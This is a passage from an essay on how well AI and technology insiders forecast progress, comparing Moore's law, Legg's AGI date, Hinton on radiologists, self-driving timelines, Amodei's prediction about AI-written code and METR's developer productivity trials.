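Moore knew how hard it was to make chips, but he didn't think the remaining difficulties required a discovery. He wrote that reducing the share of faulty chips required no fundamental research: "Only the engineering effort is needed." Szilard couldn't have said that about the chain reaction in 1934, because he didn't know which element would sustain it.

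Ten years later, at Intel, Moore predicted that the growth would slow down. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had become 20 times bigger, and finer lines allowed 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explain a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less space. Moore expected chips to keep getting bigger and lines finer, but he thought clever design could contribute only another factor of four because so little wasted space was left. He concluded that by the end of the decade the number of components might double only every two years.

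Someone who extended the curve would have missed this. A memory chip of 1975 stored 16,384 bits. Doubling every year would have raised that to about 17 billion by 1995, and doubling every two years to about 17 million. Intel's Pentium processor of 1995 had nearly 5 million transistors. Processors are less dense than memory chips, so the comparison is rough, but yearly doubling would have overshot by a factor of thousands. In this case, knowing where the difficulties lay led an insider to forecast slower growth than the trend implied, and the forecast was more accurate.

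Moore also had some control over the result. According to Fortune (2015), Intel and other companies needed considerable engineering effort to make his "law" come true. The industry came to treat the forecast as a target, and Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports that Moore agreed it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The article also gives a rival explanation from Wally Rhines, a former chief executive in the industry, who attributes the steady pace to a learning curve. On that view, chips would have improved at much the same rate if Moore had never published his forecast.

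### A date that stayed put

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has predicted human-level AI for about the same date since before the company existed. In 2009 he published a probability curve with a peak in the mid-2020s and a mean of about 2028, according to Aigazine. At the end of 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He gave the same odds for "minimal AGI" in a recent interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

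The wait that Legg predicted shrank from 19 years to about two as time passed, as it should if nothing unexpected happens. The researchers in Grace's surveys changed their minds much more. Between 2016 and 2023, their date for HLMI moved 14 years closer to Legg's, though HLMI is a higher standard than minimal AGI.

It is too early to judge Legg's forecast, which gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. The mid-2020s have passed without general agreement that AGI exists. If 2028 passes the same way, that will count only mildly against the forecast. People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis belongs with those exceptional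 achievements, but it doesn't show that Claude can do everything an ordinary office worker does.

### What the successful forecasters had

Moore extrapolated from a measured quantity, as did the OpenAI researchers who discovered the scaling laws. Legg has said he reasoned from the growth of computing power and data. Noam Brown had seen how much extra thinking time helped in poker. Some insiders also had unpublished results, as Demis Hassabis probably did when he said a Millennium problem was close to being solved. Most of these forecasters could put effort or money into making their forecasts come true. Michael Bowling is an exception, because he was right about Go without working on AlphaGo.

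Amodei had all three advantages when he worked on scaling at OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he recalls measuring the trends when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and predicting that they would continue when models cost hundreds of millions or more. Many people inside and outside OpenAI disagreed. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says that in 2019 he gave the idea about a 50% chance, which he thought was much higher than anyone else would have given it. He gave both accounts years later, when it was known that he had been right.

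These advantages can't fully explain the difference, because some insiders who were too early also had them. It may matter more that Moore predicted the same thing he had measured, which was components. Insiders who were too early had often measured one thing, such as accuracy on a set of images, and predicted another, such as the future of a profession.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals were still training radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

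Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scans to order, discuss difficult cases with them and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton was an expert in the method but was judging somebody else's profession, and he knew most about the part of it that suited neural networks. The AI researchers in Grace's survey may have made a similar mistake when they expected machines to replace surgeons long before replacing AI researchers.

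Engineers who worked on self-driving cars knew their own problem much better, but many were still too early. In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eldest son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, wouldn't need one. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, about a year after that deadline, but most teenagers elsewhere still needed a licence. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but no Tesla had made the trip by then.

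Urmson, like Moore, had set a goal he could work towards, so control over the effort isn't enough to make a forecast come true. Moore could see how to do most of the remaining work, but Urmson's team had to deal with rare situations on the road and couldn't list them all in advance.

Rare mistakes also make a demonstration a poor guide to when a service will be ready. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. It will complete a ten-mile demonstration without one 99% of the time, but a fleet of these cars driving a million miles a day would make about a thousand dangerous mistakes a day. Making the service ready may take many more years of work, even though the cars already look finished in the demonstration.

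### Ninety per cent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant, and whether he was right depends a lot on that.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the forecast generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone. A little over seven months after the speech, it estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code Anthropic merged, or added to its shared software. A few teams had reached 90%. Three months later, the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's measured share of merged code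 was just over 80% in May 2026. This figure may be slightly low, because the company can't trace every line and other software generated some of the rest.

The shares are much smaller for programmers in general. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, examined more than 30 million contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub, using a program that recognises AI-written code. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers.

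| Period | Code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | new Python functions in the United States | 29% |
| Before February 2025 | merged at Anthropic | a few per cent |
| October 2025 | merged at Anthropic | about 50% (Redwood Research's estimate) |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | production code of 4.2 million developers | 26.9% |
| May 2026 | merged at Anthropic | more than 80% |

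Amodei's forecast was at least eight months too early for Anthropic, where the measured share was still below 90% in May 2026. But it was closer than a forecast of no change. When the share was about 50%, he was off by 40 points, and someone who had expected it to stay at a few per cent would have been off by more. For programmers as a whole, his forecast was badly wrong. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) disagrees, and suggests that AI was probably writing at least 90% of all new lines by March 2026, partly because people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. That may be right if we count code that never reaches a company's products, but the article gives no measurement.

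Even an accurate percentage would be a poor measure of how useful AI is. The *Science* study found that AI was writing 29% of American Python functions but had raised programmers' output by only 3.6%. Amodei told Patel that the share of lines AI writes is a "very weak criterion", and that people had wrongly thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer software engineers.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

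*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR that compared what experts expected from AI with how long programmers took. The 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task.

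Before the results were known, 54 machine-learning experts predicted that AI would shorten the programmers' tasks by 38%, and 34 economics experts predicted 39%. Becker and colleagues offered both groups money for accurate predictions. The programmers themselves expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Expertise in the methods gave no advantage here, since the economists made almost the same prediction. The programmers knew the work best and had the lowest expectations, as the argument implies, but in this case their lower expectations were more accurate. They could also predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, though they misjudged the effect of the tool.

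They still misjudged it after using the tool for many hours. After the trial, they believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it seemed faster. The argument assumes that people expect progress too late because their work feels difficult, but here the work may have felt easier than it was, and people overestimated the technology.

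The study had only sixteen programmers, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The projects were also unusually hard for AI, with more than a million lines of code on average and strict standards. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other programmers or later models.

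In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no saving. Both probably underestimate the time saved, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI.

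The experts' forecast of 38% may therefore fit the tools of 2026 better than those of early 2025. If so, they were right about what AI would do for programmers but perhaps a year too early. METR's data can't confirm this, because the people and tasks that benefited most were the most likely to be missing from it.

METR also asked 349 technical workers about their own experience in the spring of 2026. The median worker reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked (METR (2026)). Both figures may be too high. For March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown, the workers recalled a gain of 1.3 times. The trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

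### Late about tests, early about use?

Many of the forecasts from earlier years that turned out too late were about tests, such as MATH or the Olympiad, while many of those that turned out too early were about work. Perhaps insiders expect AI to pass tests later than it does and to become useful sooner than it does. A capability forecast is about what a system will be able to do under stated conditions, while an adoption forecast is about how widely people will use it or how much it will change their work.

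A plausible reason for the two kinds of error is that researchers see their systems fail tests every day but see much less of what happens in a hospital or a large company, where somebody has to check the results, change old software, train staff and accept responsibility for mistakes. They may therefore overestimate the technical difficulties and overlook the practical ones.

Amodei makes a similar distinction. He told Patel that models' capabilities are growing fast, and that their spread through the economy is also fast but somewhat behind. Individual programmers and small companies start using Anthropic's coding tool many months before a large food company does, because the large company has to get legal approval and set up access for thousands of people.

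Patel objected that people use slow adoption as an excuse when a model can't do the job. He argued that companies hire new workers all the time, and that an AI that can read all of a company's messages in minutes should be easier to bring in than a person. METR's first trial partly supports him. The programmers had the tools and were free to use them, so slow adoption doesn't explain why their tasks took longer. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would not detect these omissions. Some forecasts of usefulness may fail because the system is less capable in real work than in the test.

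The idea would be more convincing if the same people made both errors. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for 2025, which covered both kinds of question, and only some of their errors fit the idea. The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but far too low on the computer-security test Cybench. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which it did. Both errors underestimated what AI could do, as the idea predicts. They also overestimated how much more worried the public would become about technology, which fits too. But their forecast of revenue, a measure of adoption, was much too low, when the idea predicts it would be too high. The researchers in Grace's first survey don't fit the idea well either, since they expected several feats in games and robotics too early.

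According to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. It may have grown so fast because one person with a credit card can start using a chatbot or a coding tool immediately. A hospital can't replace its radiologists that way, and a car company can't put driverless taxis on the road without permission. So insiders seem more likely to predict widespread use too early when a system needs to be almost perfectly reliable or when many other people have to agree to it.

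### What people gain from a date

Predicting fast progress helps the head of an AI company attract investors, staff and attention. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that progress was fast and that his forecast had come true. Six months after his speech, he said "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code was AI-written. Soon afterwards he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly.

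Other incentives favour caution. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that if AI stopped improving, people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. A professor who makes a bold forecast risks similar embarrassment but has less to gain than a chief executive. Moore said that after one successful prediction "you avoid making another one". Redwood Research worried that its criticism of Amodei would discourage people from making forecasts that others could check.

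We usually can't tell how much an incentive changed a particular forecast, but people can be too early without an incentive to be optimistic. The economics experts in METR's trial were mainly academics and doctoral students, and Becker and colleagues offered them money for accuracy. They still predicted that AI would save developers a lot of time, when it actually slowed them down. Amodei had a commercial interest in scaling after he founded Anthropic, and scaling worked. An incentive is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't tell us which way the forecast will be wrong.

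Anthropic made a larger forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical. By early December 2026 AI had done mathematics at this level, but the definition requires it in most disciplines, and the forecast period hadn't ended.

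### Everyone's forecast, written down first

A list of insiders who were right has the same weakness as a list of those who were wrong. If 300 researchers each picked a year at random from the next thirty as the date of a breakthrough, about ten would name the correct year and about thirty would be right to within a year, whichever year it came. If journalists interviewed only those thirty, the researchers would seem to understand their field unusually well. Someone who predicts every year that the breakthrough is five years away is also bound to be right eventually.

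Moore's forecast comes from a better sample than most. According to the Associated Press, the magazine *Electronics* asked a handful of experts, including Moore, to describe the future for its 35th anniversary. A historian could score all of their articles, including the forgotten ones. Moore's success would look more like skill if the others had also made precise forecasts and most had failed.

A fair test of insiders' foresight would start with a complete list of people, such as everyone who trains models at a company or everyone who published at a certain conference. The organisers would ask all of them the same questions on the same day, including those who would rather not answer, and would keep the answers private until the deadlines had passed. They would ask for probabilities, with separate questions for each breakthrough about when a system will pass a test and when people will use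 it for real work. They would also ask which unpublished results each person had seen, to distinguish foresight from early access to results. A group of outsiders would answer the same questions for comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel does part of this, but it consists of people who agreed to take part, and few of them work on the leading projects. METR wants to survey the same workers again and wants other organisations to run similar surveys inside the major AI companies. The 349 workers it surveyed predicted that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI. METR can ask them then whether the prediction came true, but they will again be judging their own productivity. Another randomised trial would be a better check, if METR can find enough programmers willing to work without AI.
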